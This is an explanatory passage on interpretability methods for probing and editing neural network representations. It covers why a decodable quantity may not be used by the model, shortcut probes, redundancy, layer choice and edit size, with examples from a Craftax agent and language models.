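Experiments on language models support this distinction. *Decodability is Not Causality* compares features that both the probe and the model use with features that only the probe uses. Removing the shared features changed the model's output substantially more often than removing the probe-only features, which changed the probe's prediction but not the model's behaviour.

The probe may also have learned a shortcut instead of the quantity. If a red mug is the only target in a robot's training data, a probe can learn to report the mug's position whatever the robot is trying to reach. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) therefore treats a probe's accuracy on altered inputs, without retraining, as a stronger form of decodability. Here, the test would be to change the instruction to name a blue bowl and check whether the probe reports the bowl's position.

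If several parts of the network carry the quantity, editing one may not change the behaviour. Makelov and colleagues mention that some components are idle until an edit disturbs the usual ones, and then take over their role. The Craftax agent has a buffer of past observations, so an edit to the current step may leave information about the old goal in the buffer. Researchers can test for such redundancy by editing more layers and time steps together until the behaviour changes.

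An edit in the wrong layer can fail to change the agent's behavior even if it changes the right quantity. By a late layer, for example, the network may already have used the goal to choose an action. If the edit is in an early layer, later layers may recompute the original goal from the observation. Repeating the edit at each layer would help distinguish these cases from ones where the agent never uses the quantity.

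An edit can also fail because it is too small to outweigh the other evidence the network receives, or because it is too large, as in Sokoban. A sensible starting point is the size that makes the probe output the intended value. Researchers can then try larger and smaller edits and compare each with random vectors of the same length. The account of the Craftax experiment doesn't give the layers or edit sizes tried, so its negative result can't rule out these explanations.

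A failed edit is more informative if the same method succeeds in changing something else. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), researchers steered a language model along the direction that most affected a probe's prediction. The experiment failed a check they had specified in advance, so they drew no conclusion from it about whether the model used the decoded answer. In Craftax, a comparable check would be to steer the agent's next move. If that also failed, the failure to change the agent's goals would not be evidence that it has no goals.
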